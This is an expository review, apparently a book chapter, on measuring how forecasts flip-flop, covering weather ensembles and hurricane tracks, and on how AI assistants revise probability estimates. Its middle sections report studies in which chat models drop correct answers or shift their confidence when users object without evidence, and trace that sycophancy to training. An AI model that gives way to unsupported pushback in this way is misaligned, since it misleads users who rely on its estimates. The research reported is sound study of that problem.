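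A score of 1 means no swings, and a score near 0 means many large ones. Ruth and colleagues worked through 14 forecasts of the maximum temperature in Chicago on 30 April 2007. The automated forecasts for the weather station began at 72°F and ended at 73°F, but their revisions added up to 37 degrees, and only 9 of the 13 revisions were acceptable. The score was (9 + 0.33) ÷ (13 + 12.33) = 0.37. Human forecasters made no unacceptable revisions and scored 0.65.

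The score depends heavily on the threshold. At 40 points, none of the revisions in the supplier conversation is large enough to count as a swing, and the score is 0.65. At 10 points, the first two revisions are both swings. The third moves the estimate towards 100%, so it is acceptable only if the pumps arrive on time. The score is 0.18 if they do and 0.09 if they are late. Ruth and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the scores but had little effect on how their three forecasting systems compared.

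They also show that a service can easily raise its score. A nationwide gridded version of the automated guidance scored 0.73 for Chicago, and they attribute its steadiness to averaging the two latest model runs. In their tests, the averaging made little difference to accuracy.

In *Forecast Inconsistencies*, Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson compare successive forecast maps of a region, issued 12 hours apart. They divide the difference by the average standard deviation of the values on the two maps, because maps with strong contrasts tend to differ more. They count a change as a jump if it exceeds half the typical change for that type of forecast. They call one jump a "flip", two in opposite directions a "flip-flop", and three in alternating directions a "flip-flop-flip".

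A series of forecasts for 23 February 2008 prompted the study. The first showed a ridge of high pressure over Britain, the second showed winds blowing more directly from the west, and the third showed the ridge again. The *ensemble mean* (the average of all the runs in the ensemble) jumped along with the *control forecast* (a single run from the best estimate of the starting conditions). Over about two and a half years of forecasts from ECMWF and the UK Met Office, the ensemble mean flipped about as often as the control but had noticeably fewer flip-flops.

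The two types of forecast flipped a similar number of times, but the ensemble mean changed less on average, especially at long lead times. The flip counts don't reflect this difference because each type has its own threshold, so a forecast whose changes are all small can flip as often as one whose changes are all large.

Successive forecasts of a hurricane's track can swing from one side of a city to the other, which is called the "windshield wiper" effect. *Spare change* (Fowler, Brown and colleagues, 2015) discusses how to measure it. Their method, as Richardson describes it, counts how often successive forecasts cross a fixed reference track, such as the one the storm actually took. Forecasts 5 km to the right, then 5 km to the left, then 5 km to the right cross it twice. Forecasts 200 km, 20 km and 180 km to the right never cross it, despite jumps of 180 and 160 km. Fowler and colleagues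 therefore warn that biased forecasts can look consistent.

For probabilities, a crossing count could use the buyer's decision threshold as its reference, since each crossing would then be a change of plan. The outcome wouldn't work as the reference, because a yes-or-no event ends at 0% or 100% and no estimate can cross either. The buyer cares about the count at that one threshold, while the Flip-Flop Index adds up the repeat crossings across everyone's thresholds.

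### Comparing whole ensembles

An ensemble can change a great deal while its average stays the same. Suppose all 20 runs predict 20°C, and in the next ensemble ten predict 18°C and ten predict 22°C. The ensemble mean hasn't moved, but a gardener or a power company would want to know about the change. Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger (2020), in *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, therefore measured jumpiness with a *divergence* that takes account of every run. For two ensembles f and g, it is

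d(f, g) = average |fᵢ − gⱼ| − ½ average |fᵢ − fⱼ| − ½ average |gᵢ − gⱼ|

The first term is the average distance between a run in one ensemble and a run in the other. The other two terms subtract half the average distance between runs within each ensemble, so two identical ensembles have a divergence of zero however widely their runs are spread. In the temperature example, every run in the first ensemble is 2 degrees from every run in the second, so the first term is 2. The runs in the first ensemble are all the same, so the second term is 0. In the second ensemble, two runs drawn at random (with a run allowed to pair with itself) differ by 4 degrees half the time and are otherwise the same, so their average distance is 2, and half of that is 1. The divergence is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1°C.

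For a yes-or-no event, each run is 1 or 0. Let p be the share of ones in the first ensemble and q the share in the second. A run from the first differs from a run from the second with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs from the first differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The divergence is therefore

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)²

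This is the squared revision, so the divergences along an estimate stream add up to its movement, which the economists Augenblick and Rabin compare with uncertainty reduction. Replacing the second ensemble with the outcome in the same formula gives the Brier score.

Pappenberger, Bogner and colleagues (2011), in *Forecast convergence score*, had already averaged squared changes in probability to study flood forecasts at 1,025 river gauges in Europe. Despite the score's name, low values mean consistency, the opposite of Ruth and colleagues' score. For small river basins it was 0.037 for single high-resolution forecasts and 0.009 for ensembles. A single forecast puts the probability that a river will exceed a given level at either 0 or 1, so 0.037 means that about 3.7% of the pairs of forecasts contradicted each other.

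To separate flip-flops from trends, Richardson and colleagues calculate a *Divergence Index*. They add up the divergences between successive forecasts, subtract the divergence between the first and the last, and average the result. The index works less well with squared differences between probabilities than with temperatures from single forecasts. A steady trend should score zero, but if an estimate rises from 60% to 70% and then to 80%, the two successive divergences are 0.01 each and the divergence between the first and last is 0.04, which leaves −0.02.

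Absolute differences avoid the problem. *Skill and consistency of ECMWF forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone genesis* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2025) uses them for the probability that a tropical storm will form. Its formula gives the supplier conversation a score of (80 − 10) ÷ 3 = 23.3 points, close to its Flip-Flop Index of 22.5. The two measures give the same result for any set of three estimates.

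### When and why forecasts jump

The 2020 paper applied the full divergence to ECMWF forecasts of two large-scale pressure patterns that affect European winters. It covered 361 winter days, with forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The largest jumps between successive ensembles tended to occur 7 to 9 days before the event. Closer to the event, little uncertainty remains, so successive ensembles differ less. Much further ahead, each ensemble shows little more than the normal range of winter weather, so successive ensembles look alike.

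In single forecasts, by contrast, the jumps keep growing with lead time. Once a forecast has lost all skill, it amounts to a random draw from past winters. If the pattern follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two such draws differ by 2σ ÷ √π on average, or about 1.13σ. The control forecasts were approaching that limit by day 15. Likewise, an assistant that states one confident guess about a distant event could give quite different guesses each time. Its answer would hardly change if it gave the long-run frequency instead.

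For one of the patterns, the North Atlantic Oscillation, the average Divergence Index was 0.42 for the control forecast, 0.14 for the ensemble mean and 0.01 for the whole ensemble. The first two figures can be compared directly, and averaging the runs removed about two-thirds of the jumpiness. The third figure exaggerates the benefit of an ensemble. Its formula subtracts the spread within each ensemble, so a small shift in a wide ensemble counts for much less than the same shift in a single forecast. In the yes-or-no case, for example, a 10-point revision has a divergence of only 0.01.

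Richardson's thesis also reports how much hurricane forecasts normally change. When ECMWF, the UK Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction update a forecast of a storm's position five days ahead, the ensemble mean typically shifts 80 to 90 km sideways from the forecast made 12 hours earlier. For forecasts three days ahead, it shifts about 50 km. Hurricane Laura in August 2020 was an extreme case for ECMWF, whose ensemble alternated between the western and central Gulf coast as the most likely place for landfall. The American ensemble also changed a lot, but mostly in one direction, from a position too far east towards the right one. Its Divergence Index was ordinary, although its average divergence was unusually high.

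The three centres seldom had their jumpiest forecasts for the same storms. Only one of 139 cases from 2019 to 2021 was an outlier on the Divergence Index for more than one centre. If difficult weather were the main cause, the centres' outliers should have coincided more often. Richardson suggests that faults in the individual models or the limited number of runs are more likely explanations.

Ensembles with fewer runs give noisier probabilities. If the true chance is 50%, the share of runs that predict the event has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points with 50 runs and 11 with 20. Richardson simulated sequences of 17 forecasts in which this sampling noise was the only source of flip-flops. A Divergence Index above 10 points was very unlikely with 50 runs, but with 20 runs it occurred in more than 5% of the sequences in the jumpiest scenario. The same problem affects anyone who gets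 a probability by asking an assistant the same question 20 times and counting the answers.

Forecasts for some real storms flip-flopped more than noise could explain. In the central and eastern Atlantic, the median index for forecasts of storm formation was 8.75 points, compared with 3.5 to 4 elsewhere. Of the 97 storms, Lorenzo in 2019 had the jumpiest forecasts. For days, forecasts that started from midnight observations (Greenwich time) gave a higher probability than those that started from noon observations, so the estimate kept rising and falling. The measure led researchers to a likely fault in the forecasting process. Winds in the midnight forecasts were significantly stronger, which suggests a systematic difference in how ECMWF prepares the starting conditions at the two times.

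### What the measures leave out

The table applies several measures to invented estimate streams for an order that arrives on time. The convergence score uses a threshold of 10 points. The flip-flop counts follow Zsótér and colleagues, except that the typical revision is calculated from the stream itself rather than from years of forecasts.

| Estimates | Flip-Flop Index (points) | Convergence score (1 is steadiest) | Flip-flops | Sum of squared revisions |
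|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 75%, 40%, 70% | 22.5 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.235 |
| 68%, 72%, 68%, 72% | 4 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 75%, 75%, 40%, 40% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.123 |

An assistant that answers 70% every time scores perfectly on every measure, even if it has ignored the dispatch notice. Ruth and colleagues point out that repeating the normal temperature for the time of year would score 1.0. Griffiths and colleagues therefore treat too much stability as a possible sign of trouble.

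The fourth stream has a Flip-Flop Index of zero even though it moves steadily away from the truth. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) raises this objection and contrasts the index with an alternative, the Convergence Index, which uses the outcome and rewards steady progress towards it. The convergence score of Ruth and colleagues also uses the outcome, but only to judge the last revision, so it deducts little for the drift. The Flip-Flop Index also does not detect a constant bias, because adding 15 points to every estimate would leave the index unchanged.

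Accuracy tests can miss flip-flopping. The scores tutorial creates two sets of artificial temperature forecasts with errors of the same size, but in one set the errors alternate between too warm and too cold. The average squared error is identical at every lead time, but the Flip-Flop Index exceeds 1 degree in 85% of the alternating sequences and 19% of the others. A full evaluation of weather forecasts or AI estimates therefore needs both kinds of measure.

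The last stream in the table is the most worrying for conversations with an AI. The assistant drops from 75% to 40% when the buyer objects, and stays there. This is a single large unsupported revision, but it isn't a flip-flop because the estimate never goes back up. Of the measures in the table, only the sum of squared revisions registers it. Weather forecasts can have the same pattern. In an example from ECMWF's user guide, successive temperature forecasts of 17, 16, 15 and 22°C have a Flip-Flop Index of only 1, despite the final jump of 7 degrees.

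The Flip-Flop Index also depends on the number of estimates. If the buyer sent four more messages and the estimate stayed at 70%, the index for the supplier conversation would fall from 22.5 to 45 ÷ 6 = 7.5 points, although the original swings would be just as large. Dividing by n − 2 keeps the maximum at 100 points for every length, but it doesn't prevent this drop. The scores tutorial ends with the question of whether it is ever appropriate to compare sequences of different lengths. Weather services can mostly avoid the question because they issue forecasts on a fixed schedule. Conversations vary in length, so a fair comparison would use the same number of estimates from each, taken at matching points.

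Any source looks steady when it forecasts rare events. In the river study, the average squared change in probability was 0.0161 for exceeding the median flow and 0.0001 for exceeding the severe flood level. Pappenberger and colleagues call the second figure misleading because most forecasts of a severe flood are close to zero and have little room to change.

A forecast can also return to an earlier number for different reasons. ECMWF's forecasts for 14 December 2018 first predicted *blocking*, in which high pressure stalls and diverts the usual westerly weather, then neutral conditions, then blocking again. Richardson and colleagues traced each forecast day by day and found that the one from 5 December arrived at blocking through a sequence of weather that never happened. The forecast from 7 December missed the blocking but described the first few days better. Only the forecasts from 9 December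 onwards got both the first few days and the blocking right. A chart of the blocking prediction alone would make it seem that ECMWF had abandoned a good forecast and then restored it.

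## How AI estimates move when the user objects without evidence

When the buyer wrote "I still don't believe it," the assistant's estimate fell from 75% to 40%. That drop combines two changes that researchers usually measure separately. The assistant's answer changed from "on time" to "late", and its confidence in its answer fell from 75% to 60%, since a 40% chance of being on time is a 60% chance of being late. An objection can change the answer, the confidence or both.

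### What changes the answer

In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, asking chat models "Are you sure?" was enough to make them change their answers, which lowered their accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes early results in which chat models dropped 10% to 80% of their correct answers when challenged, depending on the model and the wording. Many early tests of deference combined an objection with the user's own answer, so they couldn't show whether the objection or the answer made the models defer.

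In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answer 200 trivia questions. It got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways, changing only the user's second message.

| Second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly" | 4 | 12 | 55.5% |
| Objection with no alternative | 12 | 71 | 30% |
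| Wrong answer, no objection | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Objection and wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |
| Correct answer, no objection | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| Objection and correct answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |

Most of the losses in the last two rows are scoring errors, because the first answer was already acceptable.

Most of the effect comes from naming an answer rather than from objecting. The AI corrected 57 errors when the user only named the correct answer and 65 when the user also objected. Naming a wrong answer did more harm without an objection than with one. Tran found the same pattern with 27 everyday rewordings. The AI switched from a wrong answer to the right one on 27.5% of all questions when the message named the correct answer, compared with 2.6% when it named no answer.

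When the user objected without suggesting another answer, the model abandoned 60% of its right answers and corrected only 15% of its wrong ones. Tran compares the effect to added randomness. The imbalance makes sense because a trivia question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that abandons a wrong answer usually picks another wrong one.

The buyer's question, however, has only two possible answers, so even a bare objection like "I still don't believe it" identifies the alternative, that the pumps will be late. The experiments with named answers are therefore the closer comparison.

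A model's certainty protects its answer against a user's objection less than one might expect. Yao and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to small open models and measured each model's *lead*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its answer and that of the option the user would later name. They use *push* for the amount by which the user's message reduces this lead. The model can switch to the named option only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

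When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of the most firmly held fifth. When the user named another option instead, trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, and OLMo-2 abandoned all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence would abandon firm answers less readily than loose ones.

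Merely mentioning an option shifts the models' estimates somewhat. Putting the line "One of the listed options is B" before the question shifted them a third to three quarters as far as the user insisting that the answer was B.

A model can give way more often when the user objects without naming an answer than when the user names one. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave way to bare objections 38.6% of the time and to stated opinions 32.8% of the time. Gemma-2-9B gave way to bare objections only 0.8% of the time, though that figure is based on few usable examples.

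### What happens to confidence

An AI's confidence can rise while its answers get worse. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on three sets of factual questions. After each answer, the user sent a message drawn at random from a list of eight, none of which contained evidence. Some expressed doubt ("Are you certain about that?"), one claimed that most people would disagree, one was an insult, and one suggested a different answer.

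Their main measure of confidence was the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to each token of its answer. To check it against accuracy, they calculated the *expected calibration error at turn T*, or ECE@T. Take all the answers given at turn T and sort them into K groups with similar confidence. Then

ECE@T = Σₖ (nₖ ÷ N) × |accuracyₖ − average confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total at that turn. Suppose 60 answers have an average confidence of 90% but only 60% of them are right, while another 40 have an average confidence of 60% and 60% are right. The error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

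Llama's error on trivia questions rose from 6.4 points on the first answer to 26.4 after one objection. It rose by 14 points on science questions and by 10 or 11 on questions that people had typed into Google. The model had become overconfident. Across all three sets, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose. Combining the turns can hide the rise in error. On the trivia questions, the error over whole conversations was only 9.4 points.

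The confidence that a model states in words, which is what an ordinary user sees, also became less well calibrated after the objection in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. For Llama on trivia, the calibration error rose from 22 points to 42.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model gave its later answers when it saw only the original question. Llama's error then stayed between 7.0 and 9.4 points over five turns, which suggests that the conversation had distorted its confidence, as the preceding text did in Kim and Kang's tests. Removing the conversation does not guarantee good calibration, however, since Qwen's error also stayed fairly steady but at 20 to 25 points.

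The paper proposes a remedy called MTCal, a small network that reads a model's internal activations and estimates the chance that the model's current answer is right. Its training target is the actual accuracy of answers with similar confidence at the same turn. MTCal cut the error in Llama's second-turn confidence on trivia from 26.4 points to 2.3, and kept the error below 10 points for every model and question set. In one conversation, a model correctly answered that Henry IV was the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. MTCal's confidence rose from 65% to 75% as the model kept that answer through two objections, then fell to 44% when the model switched to Henry of Grosmont.

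A second tool, ConfChat, scores possible next tokens as the model writes, combining their probability with MTCal's confidence estimates. It also keeps candidates from the first turn among the options. ConfChat kept accuracy fairly stable under repeated objections, but it slows the model down. Both tools need access to the model's internal activations, so a developer running an open model could use them but the buyer could not.

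### Reading a stated percentage

A developer who wants to show users a confidence figure also has to choose which kind to show. Tran measured four kinds in the same conversations:

- the percentage that the model states;
- the average probability of the tokens in its answer;
- a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell from the model's internal activations whether its first answer was right, and then left unchanged;
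- a self-check, which asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads off the probability of "true".

The table shows the average change between Qwen2.5-7B's first and second answers, in percentage points.

| Second message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer again, but change only if sure of an error | −10 | +14 | +15 | +1 |
| Objection and wrong answer | −17 | +2 | −3 | −26 |
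| Objection and correct answer | −15 | +9 | +17 | 0 |

Stated confidence fell by 15 points when the user supplied the correct answer, even though accuracy rose from 59.5% to 84.5%. It fell by almost the same amount when the user supplied a wrong answer and accuracy dropped to 44.5%. Even a request to answer again lowered it by 10 points. A fall in stated confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether the new answer was better.

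Phi-4's stated confidence moved in the opposite direction after the same messages. Before collecting the data, Tran had predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose even when the model kept a wrong answer, so it seemed to follow whatever answer the model kept. For four of the other models, this pattern disappeared when Tran tested the probe on new questions.

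An objection that named a wrong answer also changed how well the measures separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence improved from 0.56 to 0.73, overtaking token probability, which fell from 0.85 to 0.63. The self-check stayed at about 0.85. Although stated confidence now separated answers better, it could still be much too low. Qwen's averaged 10% after this objection, when 44% of its answers were correct.

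The direction of the error can also depend on the stage of the conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared models' reactions to advice from another model with ideal Bayesian updates. The models were too confident in their first choices and not confident enough after criticism. The buyer therefore can't assume that the assistant's 75% and 40% are wrong in the same direction.

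### What newer models do

Newer models vary widely in how often they change an answer when the user objects without evidence. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked ten commercial models questions about computer-generated images, such as whether a stack of blocks would tip over, and then had the user assert a different answer without support. They measured how often each model changed its answer and, to allow for random changes, subtracted how often it did so when the user asserted nothing.

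| Model | Right answers lost (points above control) | Wrong answers corrected (points above control) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 | 15 |
| Grok 4.6 | 11 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66 | 53 |
| Inkling | 73 | 58 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash lost the fewest right answers but also corrected the fewest wrong ones, so its steadiness came partly from a tendency to keep answers whether or not they were right. Corrections were much more common than in the trivia experiment. Many of these questions have only two or three possible answers, so a model that drops a wrong answer is more likely to land on the right one. The researchers tested ten models and, where they could, limited step-by-step reasoning to little or none.

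Models can give in much more often when a false claim takes more reasoning to refute. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user push a wrong answer or a one-sided opinion for three turns. With reasoning switched off, eight current models accepted the user's claim in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts. On logic puzzles, they accepted it in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue was enough to refute it, and in 29.7% when refuting it took at least four. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than repeating the claim.

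Much of this yielding happened on puzzles the models couldn't solve. Among the harder puzzles, they gave way in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could. When the researchers gave the models maximum reasoning, the rate on the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12.5% to zero for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Reasoning may not help as much with a forecast. The assistant can check the transit times in the dispatch notice, but it can't work out what customs will do. The same experiment included questions about quantities that nobody could know, and the models accepted the user's exact figure in 8% of those conversations. That result may not apply to forecasts, because a model can refuse on principle to invent an exact figure but can reasonably give a 40% chance of timely delivery.

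Unsupported objections may move uncertain forecasts most easily. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) asked frontier models for verdicts on moral dilemmas. A mildly worded opposing opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often when a model's repeated answers were divided than when they all agreed. If forecasts behave the same way, an objection will reverse a forecast near 50% more easily than one near 95%.

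### Why models give way

The usual explanation is that developers train assistants on what people like. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose the better of two replies. Developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then train the assistant to write replies that the model scores highly. If people tend to choose replies that agree with them, the reward model will tend to score agreement highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process mathematically. It identifies a bias in people's choices that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness, and shows how further training to increase that reward can make the problem worse.

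Data on which replies people prefer give this explanation some support. Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer replies that match their beliefs, as summarised in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). But that paper also studied three preference datasets itself and found a weaker, less consistent pattern. Preferred replies were slightly more validating on average, ties were common, and the largest preferences for agreement often appeared where agreement was appropriate.

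*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured deference in three open models after each stage of their training, using three tests. Developers usually put a model through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to imitate example replies, before training it on human preferences. After fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the deference they showed after preference training. Preference training increased deference in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

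The example replies used in fine-tuning may be part of the cause. The three models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in fine-tuning as in preference training, and their internal activity associated with deference was about as strong on both kinds of data. But many of the fine-tuning examples came from other AI models that had already gone through preference training, so human preferences could still be an indirect cause.

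Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found something similar across 741 saved versions of 30 open models. Most of the models already gave way to users before this later training, which strengthened the tendency in some and weakened it in others. In OLMo-3 7B, the tendency rose sharply when the developers added examples of instructions to the original training text.

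These results seem to conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly kept their answers after a bare objection. Every version with later training gave way more often than its base model. Yao and colleagues' explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to treat a claim they read as a clue, but learn from later training to abandon an answer when a user objects. In one family, Tülu-3, this second habit was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it.

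Later training therefore probably teaches models to back down in conversation, but rewarding agreeable replies is at most part of the reason. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, because the leading companies don't publish intermediate versions of their models.

Huang and Cai found that models built from the same base but trained differently often changed their answers under pushback on different questions. A user who has learned when one assistant can be talked out of an estimate therefore can't assume that the next version will behave the same way.

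### What the change tells the user

When the assistant lowered its estimate from 75% to 40%, it cut the odds that the pumps would be on time from 3:1 to 2:3, a factor of 4.5. That would be right if buyers whose pumps were going to be late were 4.5 times as likely to write "I still don't believe it" as buyers whose pumps were going to be on time. One sentence of disbelief would then be as informative as a tracking report that is 82% accurate. The more defensible fall, from 75% to 72%, would imply a ratio of only about 1.2.

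If the assistant lowers its estimate without a new fact or a corrected mistake, most of the drop reflects how it reacts to disagreement and is almost no evidence about the pumps. The buyer also shouldn't count the drop as a second opinion, because the doubt came from the buyer.

The exception is an objection that leads the assistant to find a real mistake. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid its calculations when challenged, and usually reached the right answer when it did. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often switched without showing any work, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. The buyer should therefore look for a specific reason they can check, such as "The notice gives the dispatch date, but I counted from the day before," rather than simple agreement, such as "You're right to be cautious."

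An estimate that stays the same after an objection isn't necessarily right. Tran kept questioning Qwen2.5-7B about 81 wrong answers that it had repeated when asked again. By the tenth turn, the model had corrected only three. Starting a new chat corrected none, but the model always chose the most probable next token, so it had little chance of answering differently. When the user named the correct answer, the model accepted it in 75% to 95% of cases.

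The buyer can test for deference by stating opposite opinions about the same case, a method adapted from Huang and Cai. The buyer pastes the dispatch notice into two new chats, writing "I doubt they'll be on time" in one and "I'm sure they'll be on time" in the other. If the answers are 45% and 80%, and repeated estimates normally differ by only a few points, most of the gap comes from the buyer's stated opinion.

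## How AI estimates respond to new evidence

The dispatch notice was real evidence, so the rise from 60% to 75% in the supplier conversation had a better basis than the fall that followed it. It is harder to tell whether 15 points was the right amount. The assistant treated the notice as doubling the odds of on-time delivery, from 3:2 to 3:1. That is correct if orders that arrive on time are twice as likely as late ones to have left the warehouse by that Monday, but nobody in the conversation knows whether they are. To test whether an AI revises by the right amount, researchers need a task where they can calculate the right answer or have a good substitute for it.

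### Tasks with a known right answer

Coin flips are the simplest such task. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven open models 100 flips of a biased coin, one flip per turn. After each flip they read off the probability that the model gave to heads on the next one. The models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If every bias is equally likely at the start, the Bayesian answer after t flips, h of them heads, is

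(h + 1) ÷ (t + 2)

Three heads in four flips, for example, give 4/6, or 67%.

The models usually changed their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often gave probabilities near 0% or 100% when the Bayesian answer was much less extreme. Some of the small models also gave noticeably different estimates when they received the same flips in a single message.

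A model that is better at working out what the evidence implies may not make better forecasts. In another of the tests, the models received film ratings from a viewer who belonged to one of four types, and had to predict the viewer's rating of a new film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions.

The order of independent pieces of evidence can also affect a model's estimate, though it makes no difference in Bayesian updating, where multiplying the odds gives the same result in any order. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested models on decisions about whether to convict a defendant. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction dropped sharply. Instructing the models to update in a Bayesian way did not fix this. An assistant with the same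 habit might lower its estimate for the pumps if the buyer followed the dispatch notice with a vague email from the supplier promising to do its best, even though that email should raise the estimate slightly or leave it unchanged.

Models may also update less reliably as a conversation gets longer. In the games of hidden information in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' revisions became smaller and followed Bayes' rule less closely as play went on. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) also finds that models generally break Bayes' rule when they update within a conversation, but suggests that models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates.

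### News about real events

Nobody can calculate how much new evidence should change the forecast of a real event, so *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses a crowd of human forecasters as the standard for judging AI revisions. Its test, EvolveCast, first appeared in September 2025 and takes its questions from Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events.

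Yuan and colleagues treated a new comment under a question as a sign that something might have happened. They searched for articles from the preceding week and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment, which gave them 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a news item. Each model estimated the probability as of the question's date, then again as of the article's date with the news in the prompt. They then compared the model's revision with the crowd's revision between the same two dates. Using the final outcome instead would have penalised sensible revisions whenever something unlikely happened.

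The study tested six small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: three reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and their ordinary Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 counterparts. The models' stated estimates matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) in only 22% to 35% of pairs, while picking one of the three at random would match about 33%. These figures are less favourable than the study's conclusion that models often get the direction right but move too little.

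The scoring explains some of this. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, while any change in the crowd's forecast counted as a move. If the crowd went from 60% to 61% and the model answered 6 both times, it was marked wrong. The models did better when Yuan and colleagues asked only for the direction of the change. The best model, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, matched the crowd 49% of the time, compared with 34% when it gave two probabilities. So these models could interpret the news to some extent, but much of that was lost when they had to give probabilities.

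The evidence on the size of updates is more consistent. For all six models, the average squared gap between the model's estimate and the crowd's grew by 0.021 to 0.025 after the news, because the models did not move as far as the crowd. However, the crowd had seen everything published between the two dates, while each model was given one item, and a forecaster with less evidence should usually move less. Yuan and colleagues partly tested this explanation by supplying all the news items in order. The two larger reasoning models then agreed with the crowd slightly less often, so missing news was probably not the main cause.

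Extra news can make AI forecasts worse. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (September 2026), Lu and Zhang gave small models 500 questions from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI and human forecasters. The models searched 17.4 million news articles, using only those collected before the forecast date. The events in the questions happened 15% of the time.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score |
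|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without news | 33% | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with news | 49% | 0.250 |
| Hermes 3 8B without news | 42% | 0.192 |
| Hermes 3 8B with news | 48% | 0.226 |
| Answering 15% every time | 15% | 0.127 |
| Market price | – | 0.074 |

News made both models slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. It also raised their forecasts, which hurt their accuracy more than the better ranking helped it. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average forecast was 20% when the search produced no usable articles and 46% when it produced three to five. Events that attract more coverage might be more likely to happen, so that comparison alone doesn't show that the articles caused the rise. Lu and Zhang also added five balanced, AI-written articles to each question, which raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 percentage points and worsened every Brier score.

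Lu and Zhang suggest that the models treat anything on the topic as strong evidence. News also tends to cover things that might happen, because outlets rarely report that nothing changed, and a forecaster has to allow for that. In their main experiment, fabricated articles moved the forecasts much further, and the publisher named on the articles made no difference.

Two changes reduced how much ordinary news worsened the forecasts. A prompt that stressed base rates, combined with a stricter filter on articles, improved Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.250 to 0.184. Making a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any article, and taking the median improved the score to 0.222. Both scores were still worse than the 0.159 the model got without any news.

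Qwen2.5-7B appeared to adjust its estimates too little in one study and too much in the other, but the tasks were quite different. Yuan and colleagues supplied a single news item and asked for a number from 1 to 10, while Lu and Zhang supplied summaries of several articles and took the median of five reasoned forecasts. The results agree in one respect, because when Yuan and colleagues supplied a series of news items, their larger models more often predicted a rise where the crowd had not moved. These failures may also be specific to small models, because a news archive clearly improved the forecasts of the 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested in *Forecast-Dojo*.

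### When every clue should help

In some tasks, the evidence can only build toward one answer. Zhang and colleagues, whose city-guessing game appeared in the first section, kept only games that ended with a correct and unique answer, so each clue should help narrow the possibilities. They argue that confidence should then rise with each turn and match accuracy at each stage. Their January 2026 study tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

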